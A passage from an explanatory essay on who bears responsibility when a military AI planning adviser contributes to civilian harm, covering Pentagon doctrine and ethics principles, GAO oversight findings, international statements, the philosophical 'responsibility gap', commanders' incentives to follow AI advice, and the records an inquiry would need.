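Targeting doctrine is also moving towards greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on an unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in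 the loop for critical operational decisions and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

### Principles that do cover an adviser

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020 and reproduced in Directive 3000.09, apply to its AI generally. Department personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses, and the relevant personnel must understand how it works. An office that turned a practice opponent into an adviser without new tests would violate these principles. They would apply less clearly to the score designer if she worked for a contractor, because the principle on responsibility refers only to department personnel.

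The principles are also easier to state than to enforce. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for carrying them out. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), stresses that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction. Her team surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, some of which were meant to improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

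Ten projects, some at an early stage, are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the office that is supposed to help these teams had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter defining its responsibilities. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had no shortage of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The example has the same problem, because no one in it was responsible for passing page 60 to the commander.

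Other governments and organisations have adopted similar principles. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for clear human responsibility for AI applications, including those that aren't weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI across the ministry, goes further by requiring the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

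The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019) considers decision aids as well as weapons, and calls for people to keep control and exercise judgement in decisions that put lives at risk. The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life. A September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI (REAIM) produced a statement that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. China did not endorse the statement, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026.

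The UK directive binds the ministry's own staff, and the treaties bind the states that have joined them. The international statements create no new legal obligations, though they may influence how governments interpret their existing duties. They mostly repeat that some human is responsible, which doesn't help an inquiry choose among the five people in the example.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

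Some philosophers doubt that any of the five would deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote or can predict. Matthias argued that it can then be unfair to blame the maker or the operator, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

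Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that it would be inappropriate to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself. He also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

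Sparrow's conclusion doesn't carry over directly to an adviser, because a commander chooses the plan and can reject it. Matthias's argument carries over better, since the developer couldn't have predicted plan A. But the developer could foresee that a score that left out civilians would sometimes lead to plans that killed them. The developer can therefore be at fault, just as an engineer who installs weak brakes can be at fault without knowing where the car will crash.

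If everyone takes reasonable care and the adviser still has a hidden flaw, like the one that amateurs exploited in a superhuman Go program, there may be nobody to blame. This also happens with human plans, and people usually call it bad luck. But a flaw in a shared adviser could affect every headquarters that uses it, while one staff's misjudgement affects one operation. Somebody must therefore have a duty to find and correct the flaw, even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

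Madeleine Clare Elish described a different injustice, in which people blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

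In the example, the commander and the staff officer are closest to the harm and the easiest to blame. It would be fair to blame the staff officer for not passing on the report about the families, but unfair to blame either the officer or the commander for the drones.

### Does keeping the decision mean keeping the responsibility?

The usual answer is that the commander who makes the final decision is responsible for it. Armies have long held commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. Commanders have always relied on advice they couldn't fully check, such as weather forecasts and intelligence estimates, and have still been considered responsible for the result.

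Holding the commander answerable ensures that somebody has to explain the decision, and it gives commanders a reason to ask hard questions before they approve a plan. But a commander can be answerable for a result without being at fault for it. Dismissing the commander might satisfy the public, but the system's scoring would still ignore civilians, and the next commander would receive the same kind of advice.

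The reply also assumes that the commander could realistically have said no. The adviser in the earlier example was right in 95 cases out of 100 and in 86% of its disagreements with the planner. A commander who rejected its plan and then lost the battle would have to explain to an inquiry why she ignored a system with that record. If she followed the plan and lost, she could say she had used the approved tool.

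This can distort a decision. Suppose that a failure after rejecting the advice would damage the commander's career five times as much as a failure after following it. She has good reason to distrust the adviser because she knows about the drones, and she estimates that its plan has a 40% chance of failing and her own plan 20%. Her plan is clearly better for the brigade. But if failing after following the advice does 1 unit of damage to her career, the expected damage is 0.4 units with the adviser's plan and 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit with her own. Her plan would need a failure rate below 8% to be safer for her career.

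A commander of good character might choose the better plan anyway, and many would. If she didn't, she would deserve some of the blame because she knew the advice was bad, but so would whoever created a system that punished her for rejecting it. The claim that the decision was still hers becomes less convincing as the penalty for refusing grows.

Nobody has measured how large this penalty is in a real headquarters, but public statements suggest that the pressure is toward accepting the machine's advice. In a speech in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He was talking about developing AI rather than obeying it, but an officer might reasonably wonder how refusing its recommendation would look.

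ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a more concrete precedent. Under a memo of 28 September 2026, officials who reject a request for counter-drone equipment must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This makes sense for equipment that troops urgently need. But if a headquarters applied the same rule to AI advice, officers would have to justify rejecting a plan but could accept one without explanation.

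### What an inquiry would need to find

An inquiry can divide responsibility fairly only if it can reconstruct what each person did. For the attack on the town, it would need:

- the versions of the agent and the simulation, and the score's weights
- the simulation's known omissions, including drones and civilians, and who received the list
- everything the staff entered, and any important information that the program had no place for
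- all the plans that the adviser showed, with their scores and the spread of outcomes
- the commander's reason for choosing plan A, which she should write down before the attack

Whoever approves a plan has to write down the reason before the battle, because people who know how a battle ended tend to remember their earlier doubts and confidence differently. A short reason, such as "Plan A cuts the railway a day sooner, and the town is empty", would take seconds to write and would let an inquiry see which belief was wrong.

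Some of this already exists elsewhere, as in WarMatrix's event logs. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's new software instruction makes developers fully accountable for AI-generated code and requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction doesn't cover how commanders use AI advice, but a similar rule for planning tools would be easy to draft. NSPM-11 would help keep the version record accurate, because it requires the government to ensure that companies can't materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

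A log that begins when the staff officer opens the program would make Elish's problem worse, because it would record every click by the people nearest the harm and none of the choices that shaped the score. The log therefore has to start with the designer's choices, and each set of weights needs a named owner with the authority to change it.

To see what that owner would be signing, suppose the staff could have expected 12 civilian deaths from plan A and two from plan B. Plan A leads by seven points but would kill ten more civilians, so it stays ahead only if the score deducts less than 0.7 points per death. If destroying an enemy unit earns 100 points, as in Atlatl, ranking plan A first on these scores means valuing that unit at more than about 140 civilian lives. Few officers would sign a statement to that effect, but a score that nobody has signed can imply it without anyone noticing.

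A senior officer, rather than an engineer, should probably own the score, since the commander already sets the criteria for comparing plans. Engineers would still have to explain what changing the score can do. Staff can rescore finished games with a new penalty in seconds, which may move plan B to the top. But the agent would keep playing as it did under the old score until somebody retrained it, so it might never find a third plan that was better for civilians than the first two.

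People at every stage must have the authority to refuse. The tester must be able to withhold approval from a program whose simulation lacks drones, or to approve it only for use against enemies that don't have them. The staff officer must be able to report that the program can't answer the question. The simplest way to protect the commander is to require the same signed sentence from her whether she accepts or rejects the advice, and to have her superiors judge the decision by what she knew when she signed.
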